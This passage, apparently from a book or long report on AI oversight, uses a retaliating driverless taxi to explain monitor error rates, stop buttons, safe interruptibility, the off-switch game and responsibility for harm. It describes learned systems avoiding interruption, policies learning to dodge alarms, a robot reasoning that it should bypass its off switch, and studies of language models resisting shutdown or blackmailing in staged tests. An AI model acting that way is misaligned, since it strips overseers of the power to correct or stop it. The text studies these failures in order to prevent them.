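Even a good monitor will mostly raise false alarms if retaliation is rare. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000,000 rides and retaliates on 100 of them. A monitor catches 95% of the retaliations and wrongly flags 1% of the other rides:

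- true alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The monitor raises about 10,100 alarms, and fewer than 1 in 100 are correct. An enforcer that suspended a taxi after every alarm would be wrong about 99% of the time.

The alarms are still useful because the company can review 10,100 rides instead of a million. At 40,000 rides a day, there would be about 400 alarms daily, and if each takes three minutes to review, staff would need about 20 hours a day. Only about four of those 400 alarms would be real, and the Claude Code experiment suggests that tired reviewers would miss some of them.

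The company could have a second monitor check every alarm and keep only those it confirms. If the second monitor is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, it confirms 95% of the 95 true alarms and 1% of the 9,999 false ones.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two monitors with independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% |
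| Two monitors that share a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 90 | 1,090 | 8% |

The last row shows how fragile the improvement is. Suppose a tenth of the first monitor's false alarms come from something that always triggers a false alarm in the second one too, such as a pothole that both classify as braking. The second check then removes none of those 1,000 alarms, and the share of remaining alarms that are true falls from 47% to 8%.

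Requiring two monitors to agree also lets more retaliation go undetected. One monitor misses five cases in 100, and the pair misses about ten. Anthropic found the same trade-off with its two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, but it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 cases of overreach.

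The drop in false alarms shows that a second check can help even when it is closely related to the first. But both stages read the same input, so if the input lacks a fact needed to judge correctly, neither stage can supply it.

Humans and programs can also miss the same dangers. In the Claude Code experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, but they caught only six, most likely because some of the commands looked harmless. Adding a human check would therefore have raised the overall catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

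A taxi company should therefore choose a second monitor that works differently from the first. If the first analyses camera images, the second could measure deceleration directly, which would rule out most confusion over potholes.

### Using weak alarms well

Narrowing the search can help more than adding a monitor. If one ride in 500 is abusive, the million rides include 2,000 abusive ones, and all 100 retaliations are among them. If the monitor checks only those 2,000 rides, it raises 95 true alarms and 19 false ones (1% of the 1,900 rides without retaliation), so about 83% of its alarms are true. This works only if the company can identify abusive rides reliably, and the monitor may well make more errors when people are shouting and kicking.

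An auditor can also learn a lot from alarms that are nearly all false. The monitor flags 114 of the 2,000 abusive rides, or 5.7%, and 9,980 of the 998,000 other rides, or 1%. Even without knowing which alarms are true, the auditor can see that the monitor flags rides almost six times as often when passengers are abusive. Before blaming the policy, the auditor should have staff check a sample of the flagged rides, in case the monitor is mistaking kicks for braking. If the sample confirms the pattern, the company has good reason to withdraw the policy, even though it can't yet identify every passenger the taxi hurt.

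False alarms can be much rarer than 1%. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored its own coding agents for five months, over tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no conversation outside those tests reached the highest level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and some they had not.

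This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the monitor missed. To calculate that, OpenAI would need to know how often its agents misbehaved in all those runs, and employees reported only what they noticed. The checks also came after the agents had acted, which is acceptable for finding a bad policy but too late to help the passenger.

### An overseer without goals

If an overseer has to be as capable as the system it watches, it might develop harmful behaviour of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design meant to avoid this, called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing any goal in the world. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an action leads to harm, and ordinary code would block the action if the estimate crossed a threshold. In the short term, the researchers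 would adapt existing language models for this, though they accept that such models are not perfectly reliable.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory for a guardrail that compares the odds of harm if the system goes ahead with the odds if it holds back. The guardrail blocks the output when the logarithm of the ratio exceeds a threshold, α. Suppose sharp braking injures a kicking passenger once in 2,000 times and driving on injures one once in a million. The ratio is about 500 and its natural logarithm is about 6.2, so the guardrail blocks the braking if α is 2. If a child is standing in the road, braking makes harm less likely, so the logarithm is negative and the guardrail allows the braking.

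Two features of the training are meant to keep the predictor honest. The training data separate "someone claimed that X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. The training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Without this second precaution, a taxi company's monitor that was rewarded whenever managers were satisfied could learn not to report retaliation.

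Bengio and colleagues then derive a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The paper defines R by grouping all possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share by. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance would be at most one in a million. The paper gives reasons to expect that R and C are small, but it doesn't measure them on a working system, and it lists requirements for the method of preparing the training data without specifying the method itself.

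The argument also gives the least assurance about harms like the taxi's. It concerns harm that requires a predictor to underestimate danger very badly, or in a coordinated way across many questions, as it might if it were helping another system to deceive people. One wrong estimate could be enough to cause a whiplash injury. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse by people and mistakes caused only by too little data, and a predictor trained on few records of injuries inside taxis could mistakenly rate sharp braking as safe. A deceleration sensor and a fixed rule are a better choice for the braking. Scientist AI, if somebody can build it, would be more relevant to conduct that takes understanding to judge.

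*AI Safety* (2026) treats the overseeing program as one part of a larger system that also includes independent verification and operational controls, which seems sensible for any overseer.

### Who guards the guardians?

The Etzionis argue that people should have the final say over both operational and oversight programs, and that every such program should have an off-switch. The people who build and use these systems will be held accountable for them, so they should control them. The Etzionis write that they have "no new answer" to the question, which no one has yet answered well.

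They add the qualification that a person using a car shouldn't be able to override its monitor, but can avoid the monitor by not using the car. A regulator could apply the same rule to the taxi company, which could switch its monitor off but could not then carry passengers.

An off-switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. A monitor that raises no alarms may be broken, or the fleet may be behaving perfectly. To check whether the monitor works, an inspector can slip recordings of staged retaliation into its input and count how many it flags. If it flags all 60 recordings, the inspector can use the 3/n rule for clean records to claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of similar cases.

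The recordings should come from someone other than the team that built the monitor. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack its classifier. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% doesn't apply to everyday use because Apollo's attacks were artificial, but an improvement on unseen attacks is much better evidence than an improvement on familiar ones.

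The monitor also needs some independence from the developer. Every alarm takes up staff time at the taxi company and may embarrass it, and a manager can halve the number of alarms by raising a threshold. Nobody would notice the retaliations that no longer set off an alarm. The company should therefore need outside approval to change the threshold, as it does to change the driving policy, and the monitor should send a count of alarms directly to the licensing authority.

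The company should keep at least one monitor out of training, as it does with some of its tests. Otherwise the taxi may learn to avoid setting off alarms instead of not to retaliate. The company should also freeze each version of its monitors, because a monitor that learns from tired reviewers' decisions could gradually learn to dismiss real cases.

*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* predicts that manufacturers will introduce some guardians, and courts and law enforcement will bring in others. A manufacturer's monitor has the best access to the taxi's sensors, but an outside body has less reason to overlook harmful behaviour, so a large fleet probably needs monitors from both.

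Outside overseers need funding. Bengio's non-profit organisation, LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI, obtained 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments in September 2026, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero says its non-profit form insulates it from market and government pressure. Public money reduces its dependence on AI companies, but makes its insulation from government pressure less certain.

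### The cost of watching passengers

To detect retaliation, a monitor has to know what the passenger was doing, so the company must watch a million rides to find the 100 that involve retaliation. Etzioni and Etzioni argue that guardian programs threaten privacy less than human inspectors do, because programs have no motives or interests of their own. That may be true of the programs, but people who do have motives can open the recordings.

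False alarms add to the intrusion. With one monitor, staff would view recordings of 9,999 rides on which the taxi had done nothing wrong, compared with about 100 if there were two independent monitors. Improving the monitor therefore also protects passengers' privacy.

A cabin monitor can pick up much more than abuse, including drug use, arguments and medical conditions. The Etzionis warn against "fishing", in which officials authorised to look for one thing search for any wrongdoing they can find. They recommend laws requiring operators of cameras and toll booths to erase their records automatically after a short time, and guardians to check whether surveillance programs obey them. In a taxi, the monitor could analyse sound and movement but save only the time of a disturbance and the force of any braking. The company could erase the video after a day, or after two months if the taxi had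 stopped hard without an obstacle ahead, in case a passenger reports an injury late.

Erasing video also destroys evidence of whatever the monitor missed. A taxi that punished passengers with bad drop-offs would never trigger the rule for hard stops, and every recording would be gone within a day. Keeping a random sample wouldn't help much. If the company kept video of one ride in 1,000, it would have 1,000 recordings from the million rides, and only about a 10% chance of having caught any of the 100 retaliations. If it instead kept video of a tenth of the rides with a recorded disturbance, about ten of its 200 recordings would show the taxi retaliating.

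## Stopping and overriding the machine

A monitor that detects a driverless taxi braking sharply in response to abusive passengers protects nobody until someone stops the taxi. The passenger, the company's remote staff, the police and the developer could each have the power to stop it. They know different things, and each could misuse that power.

### Lock or override?

Etzioni and Etzioni give arguments for and against letting people overrule a self-driving car. Passengers should be able to stop and help if they see someone trapped in a burning car, and they may have a good reason to exceed the speed limit on the way to a hospital. In 2016, when the Etzionis were writing, New York law still required someone to keep a hand on the steering wheel at all times.

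Critics of overrides reply that people would use them to speed while drunk or to drive in a rage. Cars could also become much safer by coordinating their movements, and much of that benefit would disappear if any passenger could override the car. The Etzionis answer that free societies rarely stop people from modifying tools they own, and mostly punish misuse afterwards. This is less convincing for a taxi, because the passenger doesn't own it and a fine doesn't help a pedestrian the passenger has already hit.

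Under one proposed compromise, the car accepts an override but pulls over and stops if the person then does something dangerous. Its proponents conceded that the programs of the time might not be capable of this.

The taxi can refuse a drunk, screaming passenger's request to drive differently, such as going faster, but it should grant that person's request to stop. If a company disabled the stop button for anyone who misbehaved, it would take the button away from the same passengers its taxi brakes at. The Etzionis' penalty for misuse is to pull over, so the taxi would stop whether it granted the request or penalised the passenger.

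| Who | What they know best | Power they need | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Whether somebody in the cabin is hurt or frightened | Make the taxi pull over at the next safe place | A child or a drunk adult gets out somewhere dangerous |
| Remote staff | What the cameras show, after a short delay | Pull over one taxi, or tell it how to proceed | They act on an incomplete picture |
| Police | What is happening on the road | Stop or redirect taxis at a scene | An impostor does the same |
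| Developer | How the whole fleet behaves | Withdraw a policy, or restrict every taxi | One mistake affects thousands of people |

### What passengers and remote staff can do today

Waymo's *In-car features* says passengers can tap "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen, and the car then looks for a safe spot. They can also contact support staff at any time. Jalopnik quotes the company as saying that riders can change their destination or add stops during the trip. Android Authority's *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (2026) reports that passengers in Waymo's Ojai cars can also ask Google's Gemini assistant to pull over. This helps passengers who can't reach the screen, but a language model can misinterpret a request, so the assistant shouldn't be the only way to stop the car.

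The car selects where to stop, so none of these controls works as an emergency brake. Waymo warns that the car may stop in the road if it determines that this is safest.

Remote staff have limited control over self-driving cars. Eschaton's *Word Games* (2026) quotes a Waymo executive as saying that its remote staff "do not remotely drive the vehicles" and only give guidance when a car sends a request. Tesla's staff can drive a car directly, but only as a last resort and at up to 10 miles per hour, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. Tesla told Senator Ed Markey that the number of such takeovers was a trade secret.

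In February 2026 Waymo had 70 remote assistants for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, according to The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*. A separate team in the United States handled accidents and dealt with the police. This can work if cars rarely need help. But by August Waymo had expanded to 15 American cities, where its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

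Even a large remote team might not notice retaliation. A taxi that has learned to brake in retaliation against passengers would not send a request for guidance, because its software would treat the braking as normal driving. The passenger would have to report it, and might well mistake it for an ordinary fault. Riders of Waymo, Zoox and Tesla taxis have all reported sudden stops, wrong turns or crashes (Hively, 2026, *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*).

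Remote staff can talk to a passenger, but they can't do physical tasks such as checking for a pulse. Riders who fall asleep have prompted emergency calls. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a rider in Los Angeles who woke to find firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right.

Stopping a trip also causes problems for the passenger. Waymo's operations team ended Sam Schwartz's ride early after learning of a planned protest, according to Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short*. Waymo refunded him and suggested he take an Uber or a Lyft, but he walked back to his hotel with his wife, who has difficulty walking long distances. A company that stops a retaliating taxi should send another car for the passenger.

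Police can stop a human driver with a raised hand, but a self-driving car may not recognise the gesture. Waymo's recall in November 2026 partly concerned junctions where a person directs traffic. An electronic stop command for officers would avoid this problem, but anyone who stole the credentials could use it to trap a passenger. The command should therefore require the company's confirmation, or at least leave a record the company can't delete.

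### When a system learns from being stopped

A stop button can change what a learning system does even when nobody is pressing it. In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), the lawyers Lemley and Casey describe engineers training a drone to fly towards the centre of a circle. The drone improved for a while, but then, when it was near the edge, it began to turn away from the centre and leave the circle.

The engineers eventually found that their own routine was the cause. Whenever the drone left the circle, they switched it off, carried it back inside and restarted it. The algorithm therefore learned that flying out was a quick way to get closer to the centre. Lemley and Casey heard the story in a conference presentation in June 2014 and knew of no earlier account in print, so its details are hard to check. The mechanism is plausible, though, since the algorithm would have had no data showing that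 people were moving the drone.

The taxi could learn to seek interruptions in the same way. Suppose remote staff take over when a passenger starts kicking, and the company stops counting the damage from that moment. A trip with a fare of 10 and early damage of 2 then earns 8, compared with 4.5 for braking sharply, so the policy would learn to do whatever makes staff take over.

The taxi could also learn to avoid being stopped. Suppose the learned policy chooses where to pull over, and the company counts the fare of 10 as a reward only when a trip is completed. Each time the policy rejects a kerb as unsafe, the taxi keeps driving towards its destination and the reward. After enough training, the policy might reject every kerb between the point where a passenger presses "Pull over" and the destination. The company could detect this by comparing how long each version takes to stop after a request.

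Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, explain why the obvious remedies may fail. Turning off learning while someone holds the button down doesn't help if the system still loses the reward it would have earned. Hiding the button doesn't help either, because a robot that happens to lock a door can learn, without ever detecting the button, that locked doors lead to longer runs and more reward. The designers could add reward to make up for the interruption, but too little leaves the problem in place and too much encourages the robot to seek interruptions.

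A company that uses batch updating might try to solve the problem by deleting interrupted trips from the training data, but this can introduce another bias. If staff step in mainly when the taxi brakes dangerously, deleting those trips makes such braking look harmless in the remaining data.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) works out when a learning system can avoid this problem. Its example is a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. Leaving aside the time it takes to go outside, an outdoor job is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside even though its owner still wants the outdoor boxes more.

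A system is safely interruptible if interruptions do not teach it to avoid or seek them. More precisely, its learned policy must come to choose the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. To achieve this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. When the operator sends a stop signal, the system follows a fixed set of actions, such as pulling over, then returns to its learned policy.

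The learning algorithm determines whether the learned policy stays free of bias. Q-learning, which the pricing programs used, values the next situation by the highest estimate among the actions available there. A similar algorithm called Sarsa instead uses the estimate for the action the system takes next, including any action an operator forces on it.

Suppose the taxi can drive past a football stadium or take a detour. Driving past earns 10, but on half of those trips remote staff see a fight in the cabin and make the taxi pull over, which earns −1. The detour always earns 6. Ignoring the discount on future rewards, the two algorithms value the stadium road as follows:

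- Q-learning: 10, the value of the best action available there
- Sarsa: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1) = 4.5

The Q-learning taxi keeps driving past the stadium, but the Sarsa taxi takes the detour. Staff would then stop the Sarsa taxi less often and might conclude that its behaviour had improved, when it had only learned to avoid the place where they stopped it.

Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. During an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the system's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. On the stadium road, that action would nearly always be to drive on, so the estimate rises to about 10 and the taxi stops taking the detour.

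A safely interruptible taxi also doesn't learn from being stopped that it did something wrong. Staff could stop a retaliating taxi a hundred times, and it would still brake just as readily at the next abusive passenger. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already chosen the right reward. The taxi company hasn't, so it has to correct the reward as well as stop the taxi.

The proof also assumes that the button sometimes fails during learning, because if people always interrupted the system in a certain situation, the algorithm would never learn what reward its other actions would bring there. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the button could fail one time in 10 after 100 visits to a situation, and one time in 100 after 10,000 visits. No regulator should accept that in a taxi with passengers, but a company could do this part of the learning in a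 simulator.

The results for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a limited number of situations, each of which the system can reach from any other. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether every algorithm can easily be made safe in this way, and they mention methods that adjust the policy directly instead of estimating what each action is worth. Such methods are common, so a taxi company can't assume that its own algorithm is safe in this way.

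Riedl and Harrison instead propose a button that switches the robot's sensors and controls to a simulated world, where it keeps earning reward while a human moves the real robot to safety. The simulation has to match reality closely, because the robot may learn to seek interruptions if the task is easier there, or to avoid them if it is harder. They tested the idea in a simple grid, and simulating a city street in the middle of a trip would be much harder.

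In another of their cases, the robot earned 9,967 points per run in a grid without interruptions. When a human started pressing the button only after training had ended, the robot's score fell to 5,655, but it didn't disable the button. A fixed policy can't learn to resist being stopped, which is another advantage of batch updating over learning in service. The policy can still carry over resistance from its training, so the company should test the stop button on each new version.

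The problem is harder when several systems learn together. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that each system may then learn from interruptions of the others as well as its own. For example, a taxi that loses time whenever staff stop the taxi in front of it could learn to keep away from taxis that staff often stop, even if staff have never stopped it.

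### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility keeps a stop button from distorting what a system learns. A more capable machine might work out, even if it has never been stopped, that it can't complete its task if someone switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, examines when such a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch enabled.

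The game has one robot and one human. The robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it may be uncertain what that is.

Suppose the robot estimates that an action is worth +6 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Switching off is worth 0.

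- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 20 = 3.4.
- Deferring to a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

Deferring is better by 2 points, which is the average harm the human prevents. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, even though it is 90% confident that the action is good.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

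0.9 × 6 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 5.4 − 7.4e

This falls below 3.4 once e exceeds about 0.27. A robot that expected more mistakes than that would, by its own estimate, do better to act without asking.

The value of deferring also depends on the kind of mistake the human makes. If a nervous human catches every harmful action but also blocks a third of the good ones, deferring is worth 3.6, which is still better than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model people as erring less often when more is at stake, which in this example would make deferring more attractive than a constant error rate does.

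If the robot puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 10%, it has a reason to defer only when the human errs less than about 3% of the time. If it is certain that the action is worth +6, deferring is worth 6(1 − e), so any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch.

A machine can be certain that its action is right without good reason. The retaliating taxi's reward leaves out injuries, so nothing in its estimates indicates that braking to retaliate against a passenger could be bad. If a machine with that reward could reason about its off switch, it would treat any attempt to stop the braking as human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that when people are not fully rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper advises against building AI on learned models that ignore uncertainty.

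Making the machine as uncertain as possible would be impractical because it would ask about everything. A driverless taxi, for example, could hardly ask a person about every change of speed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty reduces the value a robot can produce, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The result also depends on who holds the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler a large red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler would probably make frequent mistakes. A drunk passenger may also judge badly where to get out, but is likely to know better than anyone else whether the taxi has just hurt them. This is a good reason for the taxi to stop when the passenger asks, while fixed code chooses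 the place.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument. In their game, the robot can learn more about what is good for the human only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions a related result by Milli and colleagues, who found that when people make mistakes, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys every instruction. That is a respectable argument for disobedience, but it requires the machine to have a good model of what people want, and the taxi's model has gone wrong.

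A self-driving taxi's stop function should run in fixed code that the learned policy can't alter or delay, so that it works whatever the policy's confidence level.

### Do current AI systems accept being shut down?

Most of the evidence comes from language models, and Thorstad (2026) reviews it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In the study he calls the most comprehensive, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. The three most capable models usually found a way to keep working. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, two almost always complied, but the third still resisted in most runs.

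Some researchers see this as an early sign that capable systems will resist human control, but Thorstad thinks it supports a much weaker conclusion. The experimenters had told the models to finish a task and given them no reason for the shutdown, so continuing may have been a reasonable reading of unclear instructions. Neither continuing nor shutting down would have caused harm, and most of the 13 models showed little resistance. He also reports that a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

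Thorstad's reading seems to explain the results better than a general drive for self-preservation does. Still, some models' compliance depended on how carefully someone had worded the request, which is worrying for anyone who has to stop a machine in an emergency. A remote worker watching a taxi hurt someone won't have time to write a clear explanation. The blackmail Anthropic saw in staged tests is similarly weak evidence about ordinary use, but it is a good reason not to let a language model control its own stop function.

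Thorstad also questions theoretical arguments that capable machines would usually prevent their own shutdown. Some of these arguments concern what a machine prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He compares this with a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A machine that gives weight to what people want could likewise prefer to keep working only until someone objects. This is a fair criticism, but developers would still need to test whether a particular machine gives people's wishes enough weight.

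Developers can also train a system to have no preference about how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad describes, did this with simulated agents that collect coins on a small grid. The agents chose at random between shorter and longer runs, and collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed. Such an agent has no reason to prevent a shutdown, but it also gives up coins it could collect only by running longer. Thorstad objects that this loss can be very large. A self-driving taxi trained this way might have no reason to recharge before its battery ran flat.

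### Reaction time, traffic and the whole fleet

A person can't react fast enough to stop the first sharp braking. A taxi travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 2.1 seconds. If the video takes half a second to reach a remote worker, the worker takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the command takes another half second to reach the taxi, the taxi will have been stationary for about 0.4 seconds when the command arrives. Futurism notes that remote workers may also lack a full picture of the car's surroundings. A shield has to prevent the first sharp braking, but people can prevent repeats by taking the taxi out of service.

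The stop command must also brake gently. An emergency button that made the taxi brake at 7 metres per second squared would have the same effect on the passenger as the retaliation did. At 2 metres per second squared, the taxi would need 7.5 seconds and about 56 metres to stop. That is fine on a quiet street, but the taxi needs a clear place to pull in.

Stopping in a traffic lane can itself be dangerous. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who waited for 50 minutes behind two motionless Waymo taxis at a junction before she called the police. On a motorway, a stationary taxi could cause a fatal crash within seconds. "Stop" should therefore mean driving to the nearest safe kerb in a city or the next exit on a motorway, unless the taxi can't safely drive that far.

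The developer faces the same problem with thousands of cars at once. The example company's 2,000 taxis make 40,000 trips a day of 15 minutes each, so on average about 417 are carrying passengers. If the company halted every taxi where it was, it would strand more than 400 people and block streets across the city. If it let the taxis finish their trips and then parked them, most would be empty within 15 minutes.

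Letting the trips finish means accepting some further retaliation. If one ride in 500 is abusive, an average of fewer than one of the 417 taxis would brake in retaliation against its passenger, and the chance of an injury would be about 1 in 2,400. Accepting that risk is clearly better than stopping 417 cars in traffic. Stopping immediately would be better if the taxis could no longer detect pedestrians, because every extra minute of driving would be dangerous. The company should decide in advance which faults require an immediate halt, so that nobody has to calculate these risks during an emergency.

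Often the company can restrict the fleet instead of halting it. According to Hogan, Waymo suspended interstate driving nationwide two days before its November recall, which left its taxis mainly on local roads and minor highways. If the cars were retaliating, the company could similarly cut the driving policy off from the cabin signals and restore an earlier version that it was confident didn't retaliate.

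A fleet-wide command also has to reach every taxi, including one in an underground car park with no signal. The company could require each taxi to get permission before every trip, so a taxi out of contact would finish its current trip and then stay parked.

One person should be able to withdraw that permission for the whole fleet, but restoring it should require two people. A false alarm that kept the taxis parked for an hour would lose the company about 1,700 fares, while restarting too early would put 2,000 faulty taxis back on the road.

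## Tracing the cause of harm and deciding who answers for it

Suppose a driverless taxi brakes hard on an empty road while its passenger is kicking the seat in front, and she goes to hospital with an injured neck. The company withdraws the driving policy from its fleet the next day. It still has to find out why the taxi braked, or the next version may do the same, and somebody has to pay for the passenger's treatment. Finding the cause and deciding who pays both depend on records that the company could easily destroy by accident.

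### Preserving the evidence

Staff should copy the taxi's sensor and cabin recordings, its braking log, the shield's log, the exact policy that was driving, and any notes the taxi had stored about this passenger. They should also turn off automatic deletion for everything connected with the trip. If the taxi learns in service, they have to do this before it carries anyone else, because the next ride may change the policy.

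To work out where the braking came from, engineers will also need the data, reward and training code for this version and earlier ones.

Repairs can destroy evidence too. If engineers overwrite the faulty policy without keeping a copy, they make the fleet safer but can no longer show what was wrong with the policy. The company should also give a copy of everything to the licensing authority or another outside body, because the company may soon be defending itself in court.

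### Replaying the ride

The log should show whether there was anything on the road to brake for and whether the kicking began before the braking. Engineers then run the preserved policy in a simulator on the recorded road and cabin signals. If the policy never brakes as it did on Friday, either the records are incomplete or the simulator is inaccurate, and the engineers have to fix the problem before going further.

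Next they replay the ride without the abuse. Suppose the policy brakes hard in 188 of 200 replays with the kicking (94%) and in 3 of 200 without it (1.5%). The share of hard stops that would not have happened without the kicking is then at least

(94 − 1.5) / 94 ≈ 98%

So the taxi was almost certainly responding to the kicking. A taxi that had copied angry drivers might brake hard in 3% of replays with the kicking and 1% without, so about two-thirds of the hard stops in the replays with kicking would be due to the kicking. That would meet the usual standard in civil courts, "more likely than not", but leave real doubt about this particular stop. At such low rates, 200 replays of each kind would produce only about six hard stops with the kicking and two without, so the engineers would need thousands of replays to trust the figures.

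### Finding the change that caused it

Suppose the taxi was running version 41 of the policy. The engineers can find the version where the retaliatory braking began in at most six tests, instead of testing all 40 earlier versions, provided that the braking never went away once it had begun. They start with version 20, then look among the earlier versions if it shows the braking and the later ones if it doesn't, and keep halving the range. If the braking became more frequent gradually, they have to measure its rate in every version.

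Suppose version 33 ignores the kicking and version 34 brakes. For version 34, the company reduced the reward penalty for complaints, added recordings of human drivers from another city, and trained the policy on a few hundred examples of handling tailgaters. The engineers retrain version 34 three times, undoing one change each time. If the braking disappears only when they restore the old penalty, the change to the reward caused it. If undoing either the penalty change or the added recordings is enough to stop the braking, both changes were needed to cause it, and neither team can put all the blame on the other.

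If the braking continues after each change is undone separately, two of the changes may each have been enough to cause it, so the engineers should undo them together. If it still continues, they should look at the ordinary trips the fleet recorded between the two versions, in which passengers and taxis may have been adapting to each other. Training also involves chance, so they should repeat each retraining several times. An interrogator program could run most of these tests, but people have to decide which changes to undo.

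### From causes to people

| What investigators find | Who has to explain | What to ask them |
|---|---|---|
| The reward made braking the best choice | Whoever set and approved the reward | Did you calculate the score for a trip with a kicking passenger? |
| The policy copied drivers who braked in anger | The team or supplier that chose the recordings | Did you search them for hard stops with no obstacle ahead? |
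| Training for another purpose changed how the taxi treats passengers | Whoever approved the release | Did you compare the versions on abusive rides? |
| Passengers and taxis adapted to each other | Whoever decided how the fleet learns | Who was watching for gradual changes? |
| A monitor had flagged the braking weeks earlier | The managers who received the alarms | Why was the fleet still running? |
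| The taxi braked for an obstacle, real or imagined | Another road user, the sensor's supplier, or possibly nobody | Would it have braked with a quiet passenger? |

Several rows may apply at once. The questions matter because finding the cause doesn't establish fault. An engineer who set a bad price after careful checks is in a different position from one who ignored a colleague's warning, even if both set the same price. Investigators need test reports and messages from the time, as well as the policy, to tell the two cases apart.

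People who expect blame have a reason to hide their mistakes, so it helps to keep the safety investigation separate from the dispute over who pays. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for inspectors whose main purpose is to understand and reduce the risks of self-driving vehicles. Establishing blame or liability for an incident is "no part of that purpose". A passenger with a claim would have to pursue it elsewhere, but a court could examine the logs the inspectors used.

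### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some actions of learning machines. In one of his examples, office lifts that learn from the building's traffic leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer replies that the lifts had adjusted their own settings since installation, so it could not have predicted or prevented the delay. In a more worrying example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child.

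The argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control.
2. People control a machine only if they can predict what it will do.
3. The people who make and operate a learning machine cannot predict what it will do.
4. So it is not fair to hold them responsible for what it does.

The first step is much more convincing for blame than for payment. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law often makes people pay for things they didn't control. An employer, for example, usually has to pay when its driver carelessly injures someone, even if no manager could have prevented it.

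The second step sets too high a standard for control. Someone walking a dog can't predict which passer-by it will lunge at, but can hold the lead. A taxi company can similarly block sharp braking without knowing when the policy will propose it. Nor does control require a guarantee against errors. Matthias dismisses statistical prediction because knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their best doesn't provide such a guarantee. He is right that it doesn't, but a company that knows its policy brakes hard for 94% of passengers who kick knows enough to withdraw it.

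The third step is strongest for machines that learn in service. Matthias expected that useful machines would not be able to keep training and operation separate. The large driverless-taxi operators seem to have kept them separate, and a company can test a fixed version before release. In this case, a few rides with staged abuse would reveal the braking. The step holds up better for a taxi that brakes only when a passenger hums. If the company had tested carefully and nobody had reason to suspect such a flaw, blaming anyone might be unfair.

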